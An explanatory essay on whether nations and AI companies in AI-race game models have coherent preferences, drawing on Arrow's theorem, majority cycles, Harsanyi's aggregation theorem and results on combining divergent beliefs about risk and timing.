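# Do nations and AI companies have coherent preferences about the AI race? What social choice theory shows

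## What AI race models assume about nations and companies

An AI race is a competition between countries or companies to be the first to build much more capable artificial intelligence. Researchers often study it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In models of the AI race, the players are usually the United States and China, or a few leading AI companies.

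The players in these models are groups of people. The United States has a president, a Congress, dozens of agencies and more than 300 million residents, who do not agree about AI. A company has founders, investors, a board and staff. A group that a model treats as a single player is called a collective actor. The unitary actor assumption is that such a group chooses as one person with one set of preferences would. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions, gives a reason to doubt it. A group can lack consistent preferences even when every member has them.

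### From preferences to payoffs

A player prefers one outcome to another if the player judges it more desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as comparisons that an individual or a collective can make, so the concept itself does not exclude countries.

A player can rank all the outcomes from best to worst, possibly with ties, if its preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the player either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if a player that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

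Payoff numbers can represent a player's preferences over a finite set of outcomes if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive, according to a standard theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). If a player prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, the payoffs would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), where u(A) is the payoff from A. Then u(A) would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

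Most models of the AI race need more than an order of outcomes, because they include the risk of disaster and the chance of winning. Suppose one gamble gives equal chances of payoffs 2 and 4, and another gives equal chances of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers represent only an order, a modeller can replace the 5 with a 10 without changing that order, and the second gamble then looks better, with an average of 5. Comparing gambles therefore requires numbers that reflect how strongly the player prefers one outcome to another.

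Lotteries are the usual way to measure strength of preference. Suppose a government likes leading alone best and an all-out race least, with mutual restraint in between. If it is indifferent between certain restraint and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of leading and a one-quarter chance of a race, then restraint is three quarters of the way from a race to leading on its scale. Coherent preferences, then, are a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. In models with uncertainty, they also come with consistent strengths of preference and consistent beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

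The money pump is a well-known philosophical argument that circular preferences are a defect as well as a nuisance for modellers. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A. A dealer swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with the original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument works only if each swap is always worth some money to her, whatever she has already paid, and critics dispute that. A simpler argument doesn't need this assumption. Preferences are supposed to guide choice, but circular preferences don't help her pick one of the three stamps, since for every stamp there is another that she likes better.

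### Countries and companies as single players

One of the plainest examples of the unitary actor assumption is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Firms are not players. The model assumes that countries guide firms' choices, and in the basic version of the game each country's companies follow its national priorities. Abraham and colleagues recognise that this is a simplification. Their introduction describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers with different incentives, and they mention the absence of private firms as a limitation. They also mention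 that the two countries may see the risks differently, but they do not discuss disagreement about the risks within a country.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in a state's own interest to have a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The states in their model are rational, meaning that each chooses the strategy that best serves its preferences, given what it expects the other state to do. Those preferences mainly concern survival, prosperity and position in the international system.

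Roussel and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they treat nations as rational actors, although real policy comes from the actions of many people within each nation. Their example is the four-year American presidential cycle, in which a ruling party trying to keep power may favour short-term decisions that contradict what would be rational for the nation in the long term. They still assume that there is a rational decision for the nation and that party politics diverts policy from it. Social choice theory raises the possibility that no such decision exists.

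Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more specific about what a state wants. They model states as rational agents whose utility functions put survival first, a position known in international relations as defensive realism. They assume this without arguing for it because the case for racing to superintelligence already relies on it, and they aim to show that the case fails even under its own assumptions.

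In one of Katzke and Futerman's illustrations, the United States sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in a loss of control and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. The whole country has one probability for each danger and one scale of harm. Yet Katzke and Futerman also warn that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Those few might rank the outcomes very differently from their fellow citizens, but in the argument their advantage is simply a danger to the state.

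Other work on international competition does much the same. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each of two competing economies a security utility function, equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This language is also common outside formal models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) traces competition between states to the need to safeguard "national interests".

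Race models also treat companies as single decision-makers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each AI lab chooses one fixed share of its computing power to use for research that makes its models more capable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two profit-maximising firms decide at every moment how fast to advance. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The mathematics hardly changes when a country replaces a firm, because the models leave out what happens inside each player.

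The assumption that a company has coherent preferences is fairly safe if the company cares only about profit, since its owners can agree that more money is better than less. It is less safe if the company also cares about avoiding catastrophe, because its investors and researchers may weigh profit against danger differently.

There is a reasonable defence of all these models. As Roussel and colleagues point out, game theory has to trade realism against simplicity, and a model that included every legislator and lobbyist would be useless. If the conflicting preferences of people within a country always combined into a collective ranking, a modeller could use that ranking and lose little, but they do not always combine into one.

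### Three factions and three goals

A hypothetical country has three factions of equal size and three possible goals in AI: to lead while its rival falls behind, to have both countries race, or to have both hold back. The factions rank the goals as follows.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security hawks | Lead alone | Both race | Both restrain |
| Safety advocates | Both restrain | Lead alone | Both race |
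| Chip exporters | Both race | Both restrain | Lead alone |

Each ranking makes sense on its own. The hawks want to be ahead, and would rather race than trust the rival to hold back. The safety advocates want both countries to slow down. Failing that, they think one country leading is safer than a race, because the leader would have time to be careful. The exporters sell the most chips when both countries are racing. They would accept mutual restraint, but they like leading alone least, because it requires export controls that reduce their sales.

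Now the country votes on the goals two at a time:

- Lead alone against both race: the hawks and the safety advocates vote to lead alone, and it wins by two to one.
- Both race against both restrain: the hawks and the exporters vote to race, and racing wins by two to one.
- Both restrain against lead alone: the safety advocates and the exporters vote for restraint, and restraint wins by two to one.

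This is a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nicolas de Condorcet described the problem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates it with the same split into thirds. No option beats every other in a two-way majority vote, so the country has no Condorcet winner. Whichever goal the government adopts, two thirds of the country would prefer the same alternative.

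Payoff numbers could represent each faction's preferences, say 3, 2 and 1 for its first, second and third choices. They cannot represent the majority's preferences, which are circular like the ranking of A, B and C. The majority also faces something like the stamp collector's problem. Starting from mutual restraint, a majority would vote to race, then to lead alone, and then to return to restraint. By then the country might have paid for data centres, given up chip sales and negotiated a treaty.

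The cycle would disappear if the exporters minded export controls a little less and ranked leading alone second, above mutual restraint. Majorities would then prefer leading alone to both of the other goals and would still prefer racing to restraint, which is a consistent ranking.

A country's preferences can cycle even when its only choices are to race or pause. A vote between two options cannot cycle, but payoffs are assigned to outcomes, and two countries with two actions each can produce four outcomes. Three of these are the goals in the example, and in the fourth the rival leads alone. A modeller who gives "the United States" one payoff for each outcome has assumed that its preferences among them do not cycle.

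### What it would mean for a country to be coherent

Asking whether a country has coherent preferences can mean at least three things: whether the group has a ranking, whether its behaviour is consistent, or whether that behaviour serves its members. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

In the example, the majority has no ranking. The country's policy could still stay the same for decades if the hawks held the presidency throughout, or if whoever controlled the agenda never allowed a vote on mutual restraint. A foreign observer would see a country that always tried to lead and could sensibly predict that it would keep trying. Conversely, citizens might share a clear ranking while their government kept changing policy because each ruling party planned only as far as the next election.

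Some economists would reject the distinction between having a ranking and behaving consistently. In revealed preference theory, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose, so if a country always tries to lead, then by definition it prefers to lead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. The distinction matters in practice because if a country's consistency comes only from who holds office, it may end when someone else takes over.

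Consistent behaviour by a group may also benefit hardly anyone. Under a dictatorship, the group's decision is always one fixed person's decision, so the group is as consistent as that person, whatever everybody else wants. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat individuals as the only real decision-makers, rather than treating the group as a decision-maker with social goals of its own. They judge rational behaviour only by how well people achieve their own goals. By that standard, an appeal to the national interest is incomplete until somebody says who gains and who loses.

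What a modeller must assume about a country depends on the model's purpose. To forecast whether a government will accelerate its AI programme, a modeller only needs to assume that the government behaves consistently. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium can be in a state's self-interest, and Abraham and colleagues look for ways to change the race in line with a country's goals. Advice of this kind requires goals that really are the country's, or at least a policy that leaves its people better off.

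Scholars disagree about how much damage majority cycles do to the idea of a national interest. The most sceptical conclude from Arrow's theorem that there may be no national interest to model. The theorem proves that no non-dictatorial rule meeting a few mild conditions always turns individual rankings into a coherent group ranking. Further impossibility results apply when people disagree about risk and timing, and people differ greatly over both when it comes to AI. Other theorists hold that when policy involves two or more issues, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to almost any other. Some researchers argue instead that cycles are rare in practice. Others think that a single leader, such as a president or chief executive, can supply the coherence that a majority lacks, or that rules and control of the agenda make a group coherent even when its majorities cycle.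 Some philosophers believe that a group can organise itself to reason as one agent.

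## The view that there is no national interest to model

Sceptics about the national interest start from the premise that only people have preferences. If so, a country can have a ranking of outcomes only if some rule derives one from its people's rankings. In the earlier example of three factions, majority voting failed to produce a ranking, but a defender of the national interest could blame majority voting and look for a better rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow ruled out many of the alternatives in 1951, when he proved that no rule can meet all of a few conditions that each look mild.

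### What Arrow proved

Suppose a country has to rank three policies for its most advanced AI: to accelerate development, to license it or to pause it. Each resident has a complete and transitive ranking of the three, possibly with ties. A rule turns any list of such rankings into one set of comparisons for the whole country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for the rule:

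- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings. It has to cope, for example, with people who most want a pause but would rather accelerate than license, perhaps because they think licences protect the largest companies. One person can rank three policies in 13 ways, counting ties, so even three people can produce 2,197 combinations.
- Social ordering: the result is always complete and transitive, so the country never ends up with a cycle.
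- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers licensing to acceleration, the country ranks licensing higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the country's ranking of acceleration against licensing depends only on how each person ranks those two. If some residents come to think worse of a pause, that alone cannot change which of the other two ranks higher.
- Non-dictatorship: nobody's strict preferences always become the country's, whatever everyone else wants. A president who usually gets her way is not a dictator in this sense, unless the rule would follow her even against the rest of the country.

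Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Many accounts list only four conditions because Arrow made social ordering part of his definition of a rule. Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering.

Arrow defended unrestricted domain by arguing that people choose a rule before they know what anyone's preferences will be. This argument fits AI policy fairly well, since many people have not yet formed a view on it.

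### Why power shrinks to one person

A standard proof uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive for one policy over another if the country ranks the first above the second whenever every member does, whatever everyone else thinks. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive for every pair of policies. The proof shows that some smaller group must also be decisive, and then a still smaller one.

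The first step is to show that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose the country prefers acceleration to licensing whenever a bloc of technologists all do and everyone else prefers the reverse. Now suppose the bloc ranks acceleration first, licensing second and a pause third, while everyone else ranks licensing first. The country ranks acceleration above licensing, because the bloc decides that pair. It ranks licensing above a pause, because everyone does. By transitivity, it ranks acceleration above a pause.

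This argument holds whichever way the people outside the bloc rank acceleration and a pause. By independence, the country's ranking of those two policies depends only on people's preferences between them, so the bloc can always get acceleration ranked above a pause. In a mirror-image case, the bloc ranks a pause first, acceleration second and licensing third, and everyone else puts acceleration last. By the same reasoning, the bloc is decisive for a pause over licensing. Repeating these two steps makes it decisive for every pair of policies.

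The second step is that a decisive group can always shrink. Take a decisive group with at least two members, split it into two parts, and suppose that people have these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the group | Accelerate | License | Pause |
| The other part | License | Pause | Accelerate |
| Everyone else | Pause | Accelerate | License |

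The whole group prefers licensing to a pause, so the country does too. The country must also compare acceleration with a pause. If it ranks acceleration higher, the members of the group who put acceleration first have prevailed against everybody else, so by the first step they are decisive for every pair. If it does not, it ranks a pause at least as high as acceleration. Since it ranks licensing above a pause, it must also rank licensing above acceleration. Only the members of the group who put licensing first wanted that, so they are decisive for every pair.

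Either way, a smaller group now holds all the power. If we start with the whole population and repeat the argument, we end up with a single person whose strict preferences always prevail, which violates the non-dictatorship condition. The rankings in the table have the same circular pattern as those of the three factions. Transitivity extends a group's power from one pair of options to the next, and independence prevents the rule from using anything else about people's preferences to limit that power.

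### From voting to foreign policy

The political scientist William Riker and his followers took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita applied it to foreign policy in the early 1980s, arguing that models of war should assume a single dominant leader. Slantchev used it in *Domestic Politics and Social Choice* (2005), an introductory lecture for students of international relations, to question whether countries have national interests at all.

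Slantchev's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy had to decide how to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. In the example, three advisers rank a naval blockade, a military attack and diplomacy as follows.

| Adviser | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Kennedy | Blockade | Attack | Diplomacy |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Attack | Diplomacy | Blockade |
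| Adlai Stevenson | Diplomacy | Blockade | Attack |

Two of the three prefer a blockade to an attack, two prefer an attack to diplomacy, and two prefer diplomacy to a blockade. The president could get any of these options recommended without revealing his own view. He would only need to hold the first vote between the other two and then put his favourite against the winner.

Slantchev made up the rankings to produce a cycle, so the example is not a historical finding. The cycle depends on the chairman preferring diplomacy to a blockade, even though a blockade is the middle option in hostility. If the chairman had ranked the blockade second, the three advisers would have had single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person likes options less the further they lie from a favourite on a shared line. The blockade, which Kennedy actually chose, would then have beaten both alternatives.

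Slantchev concludes that the national interest "may not be definable", especially in a democracy, because a country has so many people with different preferences and so many options. Handing the decision to a small elite does not remove the problem, since its members must still combine their own preferences. Slantchev also calls group irrationality very likely. This goes further than Arrow's theorem, whose proof does not estimate how often cycles happen. Slantchev ends the lecture by noting that real politics does not show wild cycling.

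A country can lack a ranking even when its people share the same goals. Stodder (2005), in *Strategic Voting and Coalitions*, took an example from David Ben-Gurion, who led the Zionist movement in Palestine in 1947. Ben-Gurion described three goals for the future state of Israel: to be democratic, to be Jewish, and to cover all of the land of Israel. It could achieve any two of these but not all three. Stodder supposes that everyone wants all three and that three equal blocs differ only in their priorities:

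- The left ranks democracy first, Jewish character second and territory third.
- The centre ranks territory first, democracy second and Jewish character third.
- The right ranks Jewish character first, territory second and democracy third.

Majorities then put democracy above Jewish character, Jewish character above territory, and territory above democracy. The state actually has to choose between pairs of goals, and majority preferences over the pairs also cycle if each bloc would always rather give up a goal it ranks lower than one it ranks higher. Majorities prefer a Jewish democracy to a democracy in all the land, a democracy in all the land to a Jewish state in all the land, and a Jewish state in all the land to a Jewish democracy.

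Stodder assumed these rankings and did not measure them. For historical evidence, Stodder quotes the journalist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that Israel's two main parties avoided the choice from 1967 to 1987. Stodder suggests that politicians may have learned to avoid explicit rankings because of this kind of instability. That is possible, but politicians also avoid choices that would lose them votes. The example still matters for AI, because officials who all want safety, prosperity and a lead over rivals may seem to agree on the national interest until they have to give one of these up.

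Realism, a major school of thought in international relations, treats states as having durable interests that they pursue rationally. In *International realism and dictatorship* (2011), the economist John Quiggin argued that this suits a world of autocracies, where the state's interest can be the ruler's own. In democracies, parties with competing views of the national interest take turns in power. One party may want an alliance with country A and the next an alliance with A's hostile neighbour B, so the state has no stable self-interest to pursue.

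This problem can arise without a cycle, even if each party has a coherent ranking and voters do too at every election. A modeller could deal with it by treating successive governments as separate players, each unsure who will come next. Roussel and colleagues worry that elections divert policy from what is rational for the nation, but if Quiggin is right, the nation may have no lasting view for policy to follow.

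### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem does not imply that countries have no national interest. Arrow proved that no acceptable rule gives a coherent ranking for every possible combination of individual preferences. A real country has only one combination at a time, and majority voting may produce a coherent ranking for it.

In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) described how majority voting becomes thoroughly inconsistent when people divide a cake and each cares only about their own slice. If two people have half each and a third has nothing, the third can offer one of them 60% and keep 40%. That pair will outvote the loser, who can then make a similar offer. He contrasted this with a government's failure to prevent a famine, on which the electorate may be nearly unanimous. AI policy has elements of both. Arguments over who gets the data centres and export revenue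 resemble the cake, while a threat to everyone's life could unite people, at least if they agreed it was real.

Sceptics can still make the narrower claim that a modeller who gives a country payoffs without looking at its people's preferences is assuming that the country's preferences are coherent, which no acceptable rule for combining individual preferences can guarantee.

Some critics would drop the independence condition. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames Arrow's use of it on logical positivism, a philosophy that dismissed claims nobody could test by observation or logic. Donald Saari, in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, traces the impossibility to the information lost under this condition. Three people with the circular rankings in the proof produce two-to-one majorities around the cycle. Two people whose individual preferences ran around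 that cycle, and one whose preferences ran around it in reverse, would produce the same majorities. A rule that uses only pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish these two groups, so it cannot use the fact that real voters have consistent rankings.

The Borda count uses each person's whole ranking. With three options, each person gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. The totals are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle. Suppose three people rank acceleration first, licensing second and a pause third, and two people rank licensing first, a pause second and acceleration third. Licensing wins with 12 points, against 11 for acceleration and 7 for a pause.

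That result is fragile. If a pause is not on the list, and first and second choices earn 2 points and 1 point, acceleration beats licensing by 8 to 7. So which of the two counts as the national interest depends on whether a pause is listed as an option. Voters can also gain by lying. If the two supporters of licensing really liked a pause least, acceleration would win an honest vote by 13 to 12, but they could make licensing win by ranking acceleration last. Borda is supposed to have replied to this objection that his scheme was meant for honest people. Finally, if three equal factions have circular rankings, every option gets the same score, and the country's ranking is coherent only because all the options are tied.

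People could also grade each policy as good, acceptable or terrible, for example. Ranking policies by their median grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem had left out grading. This method works only if people mean much the same thing by each grade. If one person's "acceptable" might be another's "terrible", an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

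Sen would add a different kind of information, which is how much people gain or lose compared with one another. Measuring strength of preference separately for each person, as the lotteries described earlier do, does not help, since each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit. Comparisons between people do help. Suppose the three rankings in the proof belong to three people whose gains can go on one common scale:

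| Person | Accelerate | License | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 12 |

Majorities still cycle, but licensing now has the highest total because it gives the first person almost as much as acceleration does. Such comparisons need not be exact. In Sen's example, we can judge that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost.

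Comparing people's gains avoids the theorem, but it has limits. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, found that even when people's gains and levels of welfare are comparable, workable rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution. Comparing gains also changes what the national interest means. The resulting ranking is a judgement about what would be best for a country's people, which is useful for advice, but the government may not follow it. As Sen points out, votes do not contain these comparisons, so an election would not reveal the ranking.

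### Whether a country should have a ranking at all

James Buchanan argued in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954) that Arrow was wrong to apply to groups a standard of rationality that belongs to individuals. He and Gordon Tullock later described a group decision as simply the result of putting people's separate choices through an agreed procedure. They saw no reason to expect or want these results to form an orderly ranking.

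Buchanan even saw an advantage in cycles, because a stable majority would permanently impose its will on the minority, while rotating outcomes give today's losers a chance to win later. Garett Jones observed on the economics website Econlib (2013) that most economists had lost some faith in democracy because of Arrow's theorem, while Buchanan saw it as a reason to trust democracy more. The argument is less comforting for AI policy, because rotation protects the losers only if they can later undo what the winners did. They could restore a chip export rule but not reverse a loss of control over superintelligence.

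In his reply, Arrow defended transitivity as a way to make decisions independent of the path that led to them. When majorities cycle, the final choice can depend on which options people compare first, as it did for Kennedy's advisers. Such a choice may be an accident of the procedure or the work of whoever designed it, so it is not good evidence of what the group wants.

One compromise is to require that strict preferences be transitive, but not indifference. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, this leaves only oligarchies. The country strictly prefers whatever all the oligarchs strictly prefer, and it never strictly prefers an option if even one oligarch strictly prefers the alternative. If everyone is an oligarch, the country has no strict preference wherever people disagree, which includes most of AI policy.

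Under Buchanan's objection, democracy need not meet Arrow's standard, but this doesn't make it easier to model the AI race. If a country's decisions are only the output of a procedure, payoffs for "the United States" do not describe anything the United States wants. Buchanan accepted this consequence. In a 1988 passage quoted by the economics blogger DBx in *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he called terms such as "national interest" "confusing at best", while allowing that people may share values and agree widely on particular goals. DBx adds that whenever somebody claims to have found a national interest above those of individuals, individuals with power or influence decide what it contains.

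### Survival as the national interest

Realists hold that a state's national interest is to put its survival before all its other goals, whether or not its people recognise this. Arrow's theorem does not apply to this definition, because it does not depend on adding up people's opinions. Katzke and Futerman use the same definition. Slantchev regards it as a simplifying assumption, and a narrow one, because it identifies only the most important goal and gives little guidance when survival is not at stake.

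The definition doesn't settle whether a state should race to build superintelligence, because the state might fail to survive either by losing the race or by racing. This is so even though the definition ought to work best on apocalyptic issues, and superintelligence is about as apocalyptic as an issue can be. Let r be the chance that racing destroys the country through a loss of control. If the country holds back, let w be the chance that its rival builds superintelligence, and d the chance that this destroys the country, whether by conquest or because the rival loses control. Leaving other dangers aside, survival favours racing only if r is less than w × d. If w is 50% and d is 40%, holding back carries a 20% chance of destruction. An official who thinks that r is 10% should then want to race, and one who thinks that it is 30% should want to hold back, although both care only about survival.

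The concept of survival also contains a hidden value judgment. Conquest would end the state's independence, while a loss of control might kill everyone in it. Someone who thought conquest was half as bad as extinction would treat a 20% risk of conquest as equal to a 10% risk of extinction, and would stop racing at a much lower r than someone who thought the two were equally bad. People in the same country will disagree about this, and the definition gives no way to settle it.

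The definition rules out some policies. For example, a government that cared about survival would not let companies guard their most powerful models badly, because theft would help the rival catch up and leave both countries less time to be careful. But the definition does not settle the main question of whether to race. Katzke and Futerman disagree about that with others who also put survival first.

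A realist can answer that r, w and d have true values, even if nobody knows them, so one policy is safest given agreed weights for the state's independence and its people's lives. The realist could then say that a government had made a mistake, but could not predict from this alone what the government will do. That depends on what its officials believe, and they still need some way to combine their estimates.

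## Why disagreement about risk and timing adds further impossibilities

Sen got around Arrow's theorem by comparing how much different people gain and lose. A modeller who accepts such comparisons can rank policies for a whole country. But most models of the AI race also need a single probability of catastrophe, such as Katzke and Futerman's 10% chance of a loss of control, and a single set of utilities, which are payoffs that reflect strength of preference. If the race lasts several years, they also need a single discount rate, which sets how much less a gain counts for each year of delay. People in the same country or company disagree about all three, and economists have found that merging their views is harder than it seems.

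### When everyone agrees on the odds

The economist John Harsanyi proved the most encouraging result in 1955. Suppose that a group and each of its members compare lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

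The group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, so its utility from a lottery depends only on its members' utilities from that lottery. Now suppose a coin toss, fair or biased, decides between two lotteries. Each member's expected utility is the average of that member's utilities from the two lotteries, weighted by the coin's probabilities, and the group's expected utility must be the same weighted average of its own two utilities. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form preserve all such averages.

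Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights, and choosing them means deciding how one person's gains compare with another's. Using the theorem therefore extends Sen's approach to cover gambles. If a country's factions could agree on the weights, a modeller would have the single scale of harm that Katzke and Futerman assume.

The factions would also have to agree on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that Harsanyi assumed everyone faces the same lotteries, so people can differ in what they want but not in what they expect. They find this restrictive, because everyone wants peace and prosperity but people disagree widely about how to get them. A roulette wheel has known odds, but *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) questions whether one-off events such as a war in 2060 have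 objective probabilities at all. The arrival of superintelligence would be another such event, so reasonable people can disagree about its risks.

### When beliefs differ

Suppose a country with two equally large factions must decide whether to start a crash programme to build advanced AI. The early faction is 90% sure that advanced AI will come soon. It wants the programme for a military lead, but would consider it a ruinous waste if AI came late. The late faction is 90% sure that AI will come late. It wants the programme to train scientists over many years, but fears that if AI is already close, the programme would bring it about before anyone can control it. Both factions value having no programme at 0.

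| | Chance that AI comes soon | Value if soon | Value if late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early faction | 90% | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Late faction | 10% | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average of the two | 50% | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Both factions back the programme because each expects a net gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. A single player with their average beliefs and average values would reject it, which violates the Pareto principle because both factions prefer the programme. Arrow also assumed the weak form of this principle.

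Giving the factions unequal weights barely helps. The single player would approve the programme only if one faction supplied more than eleven twelfths of both its values and its beliefs. If the possible loss were almost 9 instead of 5, each faction would still expect a small gain, but the required share would be close to 100%. So a player that combines the factions by weighted averages, and never overrules them when they agree, must have exactly the same values and beliefs as one of them.

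In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that the problem extends to methods other than averaging. They considered any procedure in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. A procedure can meet these conditions only if one member dictates the group's beliefs.

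The problem remains even if the group doesn't have to combine beliefs and values separately. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) requires only that the group satisfy the Pareto principle and that the group and its members all satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice. The weaker version of the Pareto principle requires the group to prefer an option when every member strictly prefers it. Under that version, the group must copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. The stronger version also requires the group to prefer an option that some members prefer and nobody opposes. No group preference satisfies that version unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

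Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible combination of preferences, so it leaves open whether a particular group could avoid the problem. Mongin also addressed this by considering a single group with the beliefs and values it actually has. His result requires some technical conditions, roughly that no member's beliefs or values are a mixture of the other members'. Without them, a group can sometimes give weight to everyone.

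Perhaps people could give ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. One official might put the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 15%, and another between 10% and 30%. Economists have shown that a group can respect everyone's preferences if such ranges overlap and the group uses only probabilities that lie in everyone's range, which here means 10% to 15%. But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, found that overlap is not enough if people think some probabilities in their range are more plausible than others. They must then also agree on which probability is most plausible. If one official's best estimate is 10% and another's is 11%, the group cannot respect everyone's preferences.

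This is less serious than it sounds, because when estimates are that close, any plan that both officials like only because they disagree can offer them little compared with what is at stake, so they lose little by being overruled. Nakamura also assumes that each person cares about some choice that matters to no one else. If all the gambles are over the same four outcomes, at most three people or factions can meet that condition. The theorem therefore fits a few factions with distinct interests better than a whole population.

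### Agreement for opposite reasons

The two factions agree on the crash programme but on nothing else. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, called this spurious unanimity: people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. His example is a bridge between a poor country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want to be rid of their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat this as a reason to build it. Because the reasons conflict, they don't justify refusing to build it either.

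The values in the crash programme come from an example by Gilboa and colleagues, in which two men agree to fight a duel. Each gives winning a value of 1, no duel 0 and death −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. If they had similar beliefs, they would not fight. The factions are in the same position, because one will gain 1 and the other will lose 5 whether AI comes soon or late. If they discussed the evidence and agreed on a 50% chance that AI comes soon, each would expect −2 and neither would support the programme.

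Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto principle only to options whose chances everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They proved that this condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. A group that averages in this way can then reject the crash programme, because its members disagree about the chances.

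They also had a political reason to want a way around the impossibility results. If nobody could combine a whole society's preferences, a president who won by a chance majority might feel excused from trying to represent the rest of the country. They argue that the results don't justify this excuse, because the results depend on a version of the Pareto principle that is hard to believe.

This solution is more useful for advice than for forecasting. A country with average beliefs and values would reject the programme, but a legislature made up of the two factions would pass it unanimously. A modeller who gave the country average payoffs would therefore wrongly predict that it would reject the programme.

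Averaging beliefs can also mislead when people have different private information. Mongin describes an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer then asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. Anyone who drew a white ball will think this unlikely, since the other person probably drew a black one. But if both call it unlikely, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number was even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same problem against Gilboa and colleagues' condition, since people may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the others know. Agencies with separate secret evidence about a rival's AI programme could easily be in this position.

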